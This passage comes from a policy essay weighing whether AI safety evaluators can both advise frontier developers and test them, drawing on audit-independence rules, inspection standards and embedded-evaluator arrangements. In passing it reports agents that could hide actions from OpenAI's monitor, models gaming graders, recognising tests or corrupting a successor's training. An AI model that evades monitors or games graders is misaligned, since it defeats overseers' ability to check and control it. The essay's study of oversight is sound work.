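The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator, can add services to the list and exempt firms or transactions case by case. All other services, including tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit. The section forbids the listed services only "contemporaneously with the audit" and sets no waiting period, even though a system the firm designed the year before may still be producing the figures it audits.

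The European Union's rule deals with that gap. *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers auditors of "public-interest entities," mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of banned services overlaps heavily with the American one but also includes payroll and most tax services. The ban applies to every firm in the auditor's network, from the start of the financial year under audit until the auditor issues the report. The ban on designing financial controls or financial computer systems starts a year earlier. Britain kept both the list and the extra year after leaving the EU.

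The regulation as first published mistakenly attached that extra year to legal services. The European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014) records the one-letter correction, which attached it to the design of control systems instead. This makes more sense if the concern is self-review, because a control system stays in use after the contract to design it ends.

The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets member states ban additional services. They can also allow some tax and valuation work if it has no direct effect on the accounts or only an immaterial one. The regulation is stricter about three services: taking part in the client's decisions, keeping its books, and designing its financial controls or systems. It holds that no safeguard can remove the threat these services pose to independence, even when another firm in the network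 provides them to a client's subsidiary outside the EU.

IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) says that lists like these can't be complete because business and technology change. The code therefore also relies on the general ban described earlier, which covers services that might create a self-review threat when the audit client is a public interest entity.

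IESBA says that no protection can reduce this threat to an acceptable level for these clients. For other clients, it lets a firm consider protections such as having staff from outside the audit team do the advisory work. So IESBA accepts that separate teams can help, but considers them inadequate when the public has a strong interest in the audit, and the public presumably has a strong interest in tests of frontier models too.

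The code's prohibitions also apply when a firm sells or licenses technology that performs a prohibited service, according to the *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, a summary from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA. An AI evaluator that sold monitoring software to a developer would be in much the same position as one that sent staff to do the monitoring.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organizations that certify management systems (a company's procedures for matters such as quality or safety), is stricter in one respect. It bars certifiers from consulting on management systems for any company, including those they don't certify. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditor NABCB uses for certifiers of AI management systems, reproduces the main clause: a certifier and the entities under its control "shall not offer or provide management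 system consultancy."

The standard is milder about internal audits. Certifiers may not carry them out for clients they certify, but a recognized way to limit the threat to impartiality is to wait two years after an internal audit before certifying the system, according to the clause quoted by Italy's accreditation body, Accredia (2016). A similar wait applies when a client received consultancy from a body with a relationship to the certifier. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* quotes the standard as calling two years "a recognized mitigation," which leaves room for alternatives.

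### One client or the whole industry

The American, European and IESBA rules are client-level bans, which stop a firm from advising a company it audits but let it advise everybody else. The ISO clause on consultancy is a firm-level ban, which stops a certifier from selling that kind of advice to anyone. According to Martin, the remedies that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted for auditors included a firm-level ban that would make audit firms give up consulting and tax work completely.

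A client-level ban suits auditing, which has thousands of clients. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they copy one another's methods. If an evaluator designs a classifier for one developer and a second developer adopts it, the evaluator can end up testing its own design at a company it never advised. An evaluator that hopes to advise a developer next year may also test it less strictly this year. A firm-level ban removes that temptation and reduces the problem of copied designs, though evaluators can still influence developers by publishing research.

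EY, another of the Big Four, came close to separating the two kinds of work voluntarily. In September 2022 its leaders agreed to ask partners to approve a plan to move most of its consulting business and much of its tax work into a separate company. The motive was at least partly commercial, because independence rules stopped EY's consultants from selling many services to its audit clients. EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after the leaders of its American business refused to go ahead. They disagreed with others in the firm about how to divide the tax specialists, whom auditors need to check clients' tax figures.

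EY had sold its consulting business once before, to Cap Gemini in 2000, and then built another. Its history suggests that firms find full separation hard to carry out and maintain when nobody requires it. In AI, a firm-level ban would force Apollo to choose between running evaluations and selling Watcher, and Irregular to choose between testing models and designing defenses.

### A prohibited list for AI testing

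The audit lists translate fairly well to AI. A client-level version could forbid an evaluator, or any organization in the same group, to test a developer's models, safeguards or safety claims if it had done any of the following for that developer:

1. Designed or tuned a safeguard or security measure, chosen its thresholds, or written the examples it learned from.
2. Supplied training data, practice tasks or automatic graders for a model.
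3. Built an evaluation that supports one of the developer's safety claims, or sold a test set for the developer to train against.
4. Drafted a risk report, system card or safety policy.
5. Run the developer's internal red team or testing program.
6. Sold or licensed a monitor, classifier or other safeguard product.
7. Made decisions for the developer, such as whether to release a model, or recruited its senior safety staff.
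8. Argued the developer's case to regulators, courts or investors.
9. Provided any other service that the body enforcing the list had added to it.

Designing safeguards is like designing financial controls. Supplying training data is a bit like keeping the books, because the adviser makes part of what the tester later examines. Drafting a risk report is like preparing the accounts, and running an internal red team is like providing outsourced internal audit. Under the list, evaluators could still report flaws, explain their attacks, recommend improvements in general terms, and retest fixes that the developer designed.

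The list as written is broad enough to forbid even the harmless case described earlier, in which an evaluator protects a developer's model weights and then tests the model's hacking skills. Adding IESBA's two questions would allow that test, but someone would have to answer them, and it should not be an evaluator that wants the contract.

The ban's waiting period should also differ from those in auditing. Developers release models every few months and often reuse old data and classifiers. Two years may be too long if the developer has scrapped the classifier the evaluator advised on, and too short if the developer still uses training data the evaluator helped with. A better rule would keep the ban in place as long as the evaluator's contribution remains in the system being tested, with a fixed minimum for cases where nobody can tell whether it does.

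Under this list, Apollo could not test an OpenAI model that had trained in environments Apollo built. The US nuclear agency whose indicators went into Anthropic's classifier could not have checked that classifier either, even though few other organizations have the knowledge to check it. A power to grant exemptions, like the American audit board's, would be useful, preferably with a duty to publish each exemption and the reason for it.

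### Referrals between evaluators

Two evaluators could get around a client-level ban by trading clients. One would tune a developer's classifier and recommend the other to test it, and the second would do the same for the first with a different developer. Neither would review its own work, but both would have a reason to be lenient, because an evaluator that writes a harsh report may later receive one on its own work. Few organizations can test frontier models, so the same pairs would probably review each other's work often.

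Trading clients would still be better than self-review in one way, because the second evaluator might find a weakness that the first would have missed, even if it described that weakness too mildly.

Rules can also make these arrangements less attractive. The EU ban already covers an auditor's whole network. An AI rule could similarly treat evaluators that regularly refer clients to each other as a single organization, and it could forbid referral fees. The ISO standard has a clause about certifiers that market their services as linked with a consultancy's, and European Accreditation has been asked whether sharing part of a brand name creates such a link.

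A firm-level ban would stop testers from trading lenient results for advisory work, although advisers could still send their clients to testers known for leniency. Having a regulator choose the tester would prevent that too.

### Calling advice a test

Relabeling is harder to prevent. An evaluator could sell a "pre-assessment" in which its staff rewrite the classifier's examples, or describe the building of training environments as joint research. Certifiers have had a similar problem. Someone who submitted a question to European Accreditation wrote that many certifiers' outside auditors own one-person consultancies, and described a case in which one auditor was carrying out a certifier's yearly check while another of the certifier's auditors was doing consultancy work.

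Another question was whether the clause on related consultancies applied to such people, since it refers to "a body" and they were individuals. European Accreditation (2017) answered that an individual with a consultancy company counts as a body, so the certifier must apply the two-year rule or a similar measure.

A ban on advising AI developers should therefore define advice by what the evaluator hands over. If the developer puts the evaluator's examples, thresholds or code into a model or safeguard, the evaluator has given advice, even if the contract calls it testing. The ISO rule on internal audits rests on the same reasoning. Although an internal audit is a kind of testing, a certifier may not perform one for a client and then certify the result.

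Enforcing this definition would require access to the contracts and files, which outsiders rarely have. Evaluators could at least keep a record of everything they give a developer and publish what isn't confidential. METR did something similar when it published its recommendations on gpt-oss alongside OpenAI's responses.

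## The case for firewalls, limits and disclosure

Some people would restrict how evaluators combine advisory work with testing, rather than ban the combination or leave it alone. They accept that people judge their own work too kindly, but argue that the danger depends on the service. An evaluator that chose the threshold for a developer's misuse classifier would be judging its own work if it later tested the classifier, while one that only taught the developer's staff to write clearer incident reports would not. Supporters of this position want rules to control the overlaps that can distort a test and allow the rest of the work.

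Inspection bodies, which check things like lifts and pressure vessels, already have a method for sorting these overlaps. *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), published by ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, suggests a simple table. In it, the inspection body lists its activities and relationships, the risk each poses to its impartiality, the control measure, and the procedure that contains the measure. An AI evaluator filling in this table would have to say how its advice could affect a later test.

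For the classifier tuned in March and tested in June, the problems would include shared gaps in thinking, reused documents, embarrassment, pressure from managers and the wish to keep a client. Each of the usual protections addresses only some of these problems.

### Dividing the staff, the files and the pay

The simplest protection is to give the June test to people who did not work on the classifier in March. Reporting a colleague's mistake is easier than reporting their own, though not always comfortable. But if they start from the March threat list, they will test the same eight kinds of attack and report the same 95% catch rate, when the true rate is 82%.

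An evaluator without permanent advisory and testing departments can use recusal to separate the two roles in each engagement. People who worked on a safeguard would not test it, but they could test everything else. Apollo could extend its recusal rule, which covers financial interests, to staff who advised a developer. Recusal costs less than dividing the whole organization, but it depends on accurate records of who did what, and testers may still ask a recused colleague for help.

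Keeping the March files from the June testers does more to uncover the missing attacks, because the testers have to write their own list. They would still have much the same training as their colleagues. Suppose this gives them a 50% chance of overlooking each of the two forgotten kinds, compared with the 20% assumed earlier for outside testers. They would then miss both 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), compared with 4% for outside testers and 100% for a team using the March list. If they found one of the two and tested nine kinds equally, they would report a catch rate of about 88%, which is closer to the truth and would point to a serious weakness.

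Testers who know how a classifier works can attack it better, so withholding files weakens the test. The developer may also have its own copy of the March labeling guide and give it to any tester who asks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the files closed until the testers have written their list of attacks and labeled a sample of prompts themselves. They can then compare their work with the files, which would reveal any borderline request that the March staff called harmless and the June staff called harmful.

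Giving testers separate management and pay would reduce the pressure on them to favor the developer. The head of testing would not report to whoever ran the March advisory project, and no tester's bonus would depend on keeping the developer happy or selling it a fix. This would make it easier for testers to publish a bad result, but it would not help them find one. The same owners would also still profit from both kinds of work.

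### Waiting periods, outside reviewers and boards

A two-year cooling-off period, like the one certifiers commonly observe after an internal audit, would stop the evaluator from testing the classifier in June, so the developer would have to find another tester or wait. After two years the staff would probably be less defensive, and the field would know about more kinds of attack. But if the classifier still relied on the March examples, the evaluator would be testing its own work.

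Waiting periods may be more useful for people who change jobs within an organization. If the author of the March threat list moves to the testing department in May, separate departments do no good unless that person also has to wait before testing the classifier.

Outside review means that someone from another organization checks the test before the evaluator publishes it. Its value depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who gets only the finished report can confirm that the classifier caught 95% of the prompts, but not that the prompts covered every kind of threat. A reviewer who writes a separate threat list before seeing the evaluator's could notice what is missing. If the reviewer had a one-in-five chance of overlooking each kind of threat, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the two kinds the evaluator forgot.

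The best argument for the middle position is that a second look from outside may matter more than which organization did the testing. If the June testers work without the March files and an outsider reviews their threat list, the chance that everybody misses both kinds is 1% (0.25 × 0.04), compared with 4% for the single outside tester that a ban would provide. The real figure would be higher because people in the field tend to miss the same things, and the comparison isn't quite fair, since an outside tester could have a reviewer too. The reviewer could also be lenient if the evaluator chose and paid them, or if the two reviewed each other's work.

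In the United States, the audit committee of a client's board approves the auditor's consulting contracts in advance, which makes it harder for managers to use them to buy the auditor's goodwill. A developer's board could be required to approve the March contract in the same way. A careful director would ask who was going to test the classifier afterwards, and might insist on hiring somebody else for one of the two jobs.

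But audit committees act for shareholders, who are among the main readers of an audit. Users and insurers also rely on safeguard tests but usually have no seat on a developer's board. The directors may want to release the model as much as the managers do.

### Ring-fenced auditing in Britain

The Big Four's British firms have tried an unusually thorough form of internal separation, known as operational separation. *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), from the Centre for Public Interest Audit (CPIA), traces the idea to a 2019 study by Britain's competition regulator, which worried that auditors worked in firms that made most of their money from other services. The regulator proposed that each firm run its audit practice as a distinct business with its own leadership, accounts and pay policies. Auditors and consultants still share a brand and corporate infrastructure, whereas a structural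 separation would split them into different firms.

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, turned the proposal into a set of principles. FRC (2020) asked the four firms for plans by 23 October 2020 and wanted the work finished by 30 June 2024. It accepted the plans and made some changes to the principles in February 2021, according to FRC's *Operational separation of audit practices* (2021). The current version, FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), contains 21 principles. These are the most relevant to a firewall:

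- An audit board oversees the practice. Its chair and most of its members must be non-executives who are independent of the firm and the companies it audits.
- The non-executives oversee the pay and promotion of audit partners. Pay must mainly reward good work, and nobody in the practice may have an incentive to win sales for the rest of the firm.
- Audit work must bring in at least 75% of the practice's revenue.
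- The practice and the rest of the firm must charge each other market prices, and neither may subsidize the other over the long term.
- One or a few senior managers must attest to the regulator each year that the firm complies.

The FRC's principles allow many links between the audit practice and the rest of the firm. Tax and valuation specialists can help with audits while based elsewhere in the firm, staff can be seconded in either direction, and audit partners can take firm-wide leadership jobs. The competition regulator had wanted no profit-sharing between the two sides, but the FRC asks only that audit partners as a group should not persistently receive more than their practice contributes.

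Firms told CPIA that the hardest decisions were which specialists to put inside the audit practice and how much to charge for those left outside it. An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty with, say, a biologist whose knowledge both its advisers and its testers need.

All four firms met the deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). The regulator's latest review, *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), considers them "materially compliant" for their financial years ended in 2025. The regulator fully assessed two firms and accepted attestations from the other two. It also credits the separation with better audits and a clearer focus on audit culture.

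That credit is hard to verify because, during the same years, the firms also invested in quality programs and adopted a new quality-management standard, and the FRC changed how it supervised them. CPIA concludes that it is hard to tell which improvements came from the separation. It finds a clearer link between quality and the independent boards than between quality and the ring fence itself. CPIA's evidence comes largely from the firms and their non-executives, who have reasons to think well of the arrangement, although some non-executives warned against overstating their own influence.

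The inspection results don't settle the matter either. In 2025/26, the FRC found ethics or independence problems in 36% of the inspections that covered the subject, down from 53% the year before. These percentages rest on only five and eight findings, respectively, and cover every firm that audits public interest entities, not only the Big Four. The FRC also reported ethics and independence findings at EY and PwC, two of the firms that had completed the separation.

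The British experience has a more basic limitation as evidence about self-review. The firms added their ring fences to existing bans on selling certain services to audit clients, and those bans remain in force. The FRC's two objectives are to keep auditors focused on good audits and to prevent lasting subsidies between the two sides of the firm, and neither concerns auditors checking their own firm's advice. We therefore can't infer from the results whether a firewall would make it safe for one organization to tune a classifier and then test it.

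They do show that large firms can divide management and pay while still giving auditors access to specialists, and that firms will do so without a law. The FRC had planned to seek powers to enforce the principles, but the government dropped its audit reform bill in January 2026, and the arrangement remains voluntary. AI evaluators could adopt something similar now, though they have no regulator to check their work each year.

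### Grades of independence for inspectors

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, takes another approach. It permits several degrees of separation and gives each a label. The 2012 edition had three, which PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016), an accreditor's checklist, sets out:

- Type A bodies are independent third parties.
- Type B bodies are a separate part of an organization that designs, makes, supplies, installs, uses or maintains the items inspected, and they inspect only for that organization.
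- Type C bodies also belong to such an organization but need not be a separate part of it, and they can inspect for outsiders.

The March 2026 edition reduced these to Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). Inspection bodies have three years to make the change (UKAS, *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*).

The two remaining types differ greatly. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditor, a Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. The body can't be part of a legal entity that does any of these things, or share owners or directors with one if those people could influence an inspection. A Type non-A body only has to separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities and ensure that no one, for example, both designs and inspects the same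 item. An inspection scheme can waive the rule about individuals if this doesn't compromise the results.

ILAC's guidance, written for the 2012 edition, makes Type A stricter still. Giving advice on the design of an item counts as a conflict, and the restriction covers that kind of item in general, not only the one under inspection. No control measure can make up for a breach, so a body that engages in these activities cannot be Type A. An evaluator that helped one developer design a classifier would therefore lose Type A status for testing anybody's classifiers, much as it would under a firm-level ban, though it could continue as Type non-A.

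In the classifier example, the evaluator would be Type non-A, and the June testers would have to be different people from the March advisers. The rule about individuals would still let the testers inherit every March document, including the list that omitted two kinds of attack. An insurer could at least learn from the label that the organization had been involved in design work.

Apollo could not qualify as a Type A body for testing monitors while it sells Watcher, because Watcher competes with the monitors it would test. It might still qualify for other tests, since the standard lets a body meet different requirements for different activities. Read literally, the restriction on use would also disqualify METR from Type A status, because METR uses developers' models in its own research and engineering. A version of the standard for AI would need to drop or narrow that restriction.

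Grading organizations by independence suits a field with few experts. ILAC recommends Type C as an alternative where most potential inspectors already work with the items being inspected, and says that Types A and C must meet the same requirements for impartiality and competence. A government could require Type A for tests that decide whether a developer may release a model, and accept other types for routine checks.

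In its checklist, the accreditor PJLA tells its assessors not to recommend specific solutions to the problems they find, because this would create a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator following that rule could report that a classifier misses disguised requests, but not suggest how to catch them. IESBA makes an exception for advice that arises during an audit, which is less strict and probably more practical for safeguards that developers need to fix quickly.

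### Shared owners, shared names and small staffs

The most serious objection to internal firewalls is that everybody still works for the same organization. If the June report shows that the classifier misses most attacks of two kinds, the developer might cancel both its testing and advisory contracts. The owners would lose income from both, and the organization's name would be on both the faulty advice and the report exposing it. According to PJLA's checklist, the 2012 inspection standard lists ownership, shared resources and branding among the relationships that can threaten impartiality. The Type A rules limit common ownership, which no internal firewall can do.

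Defenders of firewalls can reply that owners also have a reason to want honest tests, because an evaluator known for missing serious flaws would lose customers. That only works if somebody discovers the flaws. A bad audit may come to light when the audited company runs out of money, but people may never learn that a classifier failed to block a request for help with a weapon. Where the public relies heavily on a test, the objection to firewalls is probably decisive for independence in appearance, as IESBA holds for audits.

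Small evaluators may have too few specialists to separate advisory work from testing. Suppose an evaluator has 30 employees, three of whom understand biological weapons well enough to test a classifier for them. If two of them advised the developer in March, the third has to run the June test alone, probably after learning much of the job from the other two. The Big Four accounting firms told CPIA that separation was expensive, including the cost of recruiting good non-executives, and firms doubted that the smallest could manage full separation. A few firms outside the Big Four have adopted parts of it, such as audit boards.

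For a small evaluator, recusal and outside review are more realistic than a second management structure. If it has too few experts even for recusal, it would have to turn down either the advisory work or the testing. Firewalls therefore favor large organizations, which is a drawback in a field that already has few testers.

### A cap on advisory fees

The European Union also limits an auditor's fees from permitted non-audit services, in a rule reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Once an auditor has sold such services to a client for at least three consecutive years, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. Britain's version of the regulation, *Conditions for carrying out statutory audit of public interest entities*, sets the same percentage.

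Suppose AI testing had a rule that capped an evaluator's advisory fees from a developer at 70% of the average annual testing fee over the previous three years. If the developer had paid $1.0m, $1.2m and $1.4m for testing in those years while also buying advice, the average would be $1.2m and the cap on advisory fees in the fourth year would be 0.7 × $1.2m = $0.84m.

This cap makes it less tempting to use testing to win much larger advisory contracts, but it does not make the evaluator financially independent. If the fourth year's testing fee were again $1.4m, the developer could pay $2.24m in total, 37.5% of it for advice. An evaluator with $5m in revenue would then get about 45% of it from this one client. The cap also rises with testing fees, so an evaluator that earned more from testing a developer could sell it more advice.

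Under another EU rule, according to the audit firm Grant Thornton, an auditor that has received more than 15% of its total fees from one public interest entity in each of the last three years must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The evaluator in this example would be well over that threshold if the pattern lasted, but the rule as described would not require it to reduce its fee.

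Under the cap, an evaluator that tested models for free would have an average testing fee of zero, so it could not charge for any advice after the third year. Because the rule refers to consecutive years, a year without advisory work would seem to restart the count. The CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the EU Regulation No 537/2014* that services required by law do not count toward the cap. Firms told CPIA that the British cap frustrates clients, who face extra cost and disruption when they have to hire someone else for work closely related to the audit.

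The cap's main weakness is that it does not stop evaluators from reviewing their own work. If tuning the classifier in March cost $100,000, the evaluator would have used less than an eighth of its allowance. It could legally do that work, overlook two kinds of attack, and report a 95% catch rate in June. Unpaid advice, like the US nuclear agency's indicators, would not count toward the cap.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

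Disclosure is the cheapest protection and the most common. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. The evaluator tells readers that it advised the developer, so they can decide how much to trust the test.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally do not discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers may feel that disclosing the conflict gives them moral permission to exaggerate, and they may exaggerate further to offset the discount they expect. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in two later studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

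Disclosure leaves readers worse off when it increases the evaluator's exaggeration by more than it increases how much readers discount the result. Suppose disclosing the March contract leads the evaluator to overstate the classifier's catch rate by five more percentage points. If readers subtract only three more points, they end up two points further from the truth.

Laboratory studies disagree, and in some of them feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge this in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The June testers believe their own report, so readers have no lie to detect.

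Competition might help too. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the values of jars of coins and had a reason to talk up one jar. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In AI testing, however, the developer chooses the evaluator while outsiders rely on the result, so competition for developers' business could reward leniency instead of accuracy.

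These experiments are about advisers who have a reason to push people toward a particular belief. Moral permission to exaggerate matters less when the main problem is an attack nobody thought of. The finding that readers discount too little is more relevant. An insurer that learned of the March contract would have to subtract 13 percentage points from the reported catch rate to get the true figure, but it couldn't tell from the existence of a contract whether to subtract 1 point or 30.

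More specific disclosure would help. A statement that the evaluator "has provided other services to the developer" gives the insurer almost no useful information. If the evaluator says that it tuned the classifier in March and that the June test covers only the eight kinds of attack on its March list, the insurer can ask another expert what the list is missing.

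## The case for letting testers also advise

People who favor bans, firewalls or detailed disclosure all treat an evaluator's advisory work as a threat to its tests. Others would let evaluators do both, because they think working closely with developers makes tests better and models safer. Apollo Research, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum have each made parts of this case, but they mostly argue for closer contact between evaluators and developers, so a defense of advisory contracts needs additional arguments.

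### What testers learn by building

Someone who has tuned a misuse classifier may know that engineers loosen the threshold when customers complain, that labelers disagree about borderline prompts, and that some traffic never reaches the classifier. A tester who sees only the finished model could take weeks to learn this. Auditors similarly claim that consulting for their clients helps them audit those clients, and researchers have tested this claim statistically.

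Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. It argues that outsiders can still contribute, because detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and one organization can gather those skills and use them at several developers. For example, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports from joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users ask for as training by trial and error progresses. Apollo could hardly have found this by testing only a finished model.

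But this argument only calls for testers who have built some safeguard, not necessarily the one they are testing. Under a client-level ban, an evaluator could learn by advising one developer and then test another. However, developers don't want evaluators to share their secrets with other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from the METR staff who now work in its offices, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Lessons from one developer may therefore be of limited use at the next.

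### Fixing flaws sooner

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if someone fixes it. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

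This was quick and useful, but even a strict ban on advice would allow it. The case for advice is stronger when the developer can't design a good fix alone, for example when a classifier depends on specialist knowledge of weapons.

Speed can matter a lot in such cases. Suppose people try to misuse the model 1,000 times a week, and the classifier from March lets 180 of those attempts through. A complete fix would reduce that to 50. If the evaluator's help gets this fix out three weeks sooner, it prevents 3 × 130 = 390 successful attempts.

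Suppose the fix works for only one of the two forgotten kinds of attack, and the evaluator misses this when it retests its own work. The early fix then stops only 195 attempts in those three weeks. After that, it lets through 65 more each week than a slower fix that worked for both, so the benefit is gone after another three weeks. The developer can avoid this trade-off by accepting the evaluator's help at once and having someone else retest the fix.

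### The comparison with penetration testing

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems before criminals do. These testers commonly recommend fixes, sometimes help make them, and then attack again to see whether the fixes work. Few people in computer security would consider this improper, so defenders of advisory work can reasonably ask why AI evaluation should be different.

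A penetration test is mainly for the company that pays for it, and that company is likely to suffer if the tester glosses over a flaw that somebody later exploits. A test of a misuse classifier is often for insurers, regulators or the public, and the people harmed by a missed weakness may have no connection to the developer. Engineers can also often close a software hole completely and confirm the fix by repeating the attack, whereas a classifier that now blocks one disguised request may still miss the next.

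The comparison therefore supports combining the roles when only the developer reads the results. The support is much weaker when the developer shows the results to outsiders as proof of safety, which would be a problem in computer security as well. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that two auditors in a large system find real flaws in the areas they have time to reach. He calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance." A partial list of flaws helps the people who have to fix them, but it can mislead readers who take it as proof that the system is safe.

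### Which assessments need independence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessments by what they are for:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the reasoning that leads from the results to a safety claim.
- Robustness assessments use methods the developer has not used, including attacks on the safeguards.
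- Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing an evaluation for the developer's internal use.

The Forum wants "independence of judgment" in all of these assessments, but its more specific requirements differ. Assessors who rerun tests must be independent of the development process, and those who review a safety argument must be independent enough to challenge its assumptions. Supplementation also requires specialized expertise.

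The case for letting evaluators advise is strongest for supplementation, which is itself advisory work. It requires no more independence than any honest consultant has. A biologist who helps a developer design a test for dangerous knowledge can be on the developer's side without harming anyone.

Robustness depends most on the assessor thinking differently from the developer. The Forum would even accept the developer's own staff for some of this work, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for the original tests and safeguards. An outside evaluator loses the advantage of a different approach once the developer adopts its methods, because their tests no longer differ much.

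Confirmation needs independence most, because outsiders want it so they don't have to take the developer's word. But the Forum also says that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. A reviewer who follows this advice will help shape the tests. The Forum says that developers may combine the functions, but it doesn't discuss an assessor that helps design an evaluation and later confirms its results.

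### Evaluators inside the developer

In 2026 the argument for closeness became an argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that evaluators have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo thinks such tests could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures too, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research argues elsewhere that evaluators need to examine more than the models' answers, because models increasingly recognize tests.

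Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. The proposal is for close testing, and its basic design doesn't require evaluators to help build what they test.

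Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The table gives the terms as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

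| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable |
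| METR at OpenAI (planned) | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; test a monitor | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks; no payment; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

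Critics disappointed with OpenAI's terms want evaluators to get closer to the developer, and they have good reasons. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly objects that OpenAI controls what the evaluators see, though it also objects to calling the assessments "collaborations." Getting closer to the developer will also give evaluators more chances to slip into advising.

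### When embedding turns into advising

Goodfire has the clearest advisory role. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. None of this makes the work less useful, but the work supplements OpenAI's own safety work, and OpenAI announced it alongside assessments that outsiders are supposed to treat as independent.

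One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert control, and Apollo may have helped build some of that training. The knowledge gained from that experience is one of the best reasons to choose Apollo, but the same experience creates a self-review threat.

Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests during the pilot and intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. By then OpenAI may have changed the tests in response to Transluce's review, and if Transluce wrote any of the new questions, it will be assessing its own work.

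Working in the developer's office makes it easier for testers to give advice, though it doesn't by itself make them advisers. An engineer may ask a tester what threshold to use and then build the answer into a safeguard. An evaluator that keeps a record of its advice would have to include these casual answers. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for embedded work.

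Anthropic separates METR's embedded team from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. According to Clubic, this separation stops the other researchers from seeing the embedded team's work. That protects Anthropic's confidential information, but it would not stop the embedded team from relying on their colleagues' earlier advice.

### Access without an advisory contract

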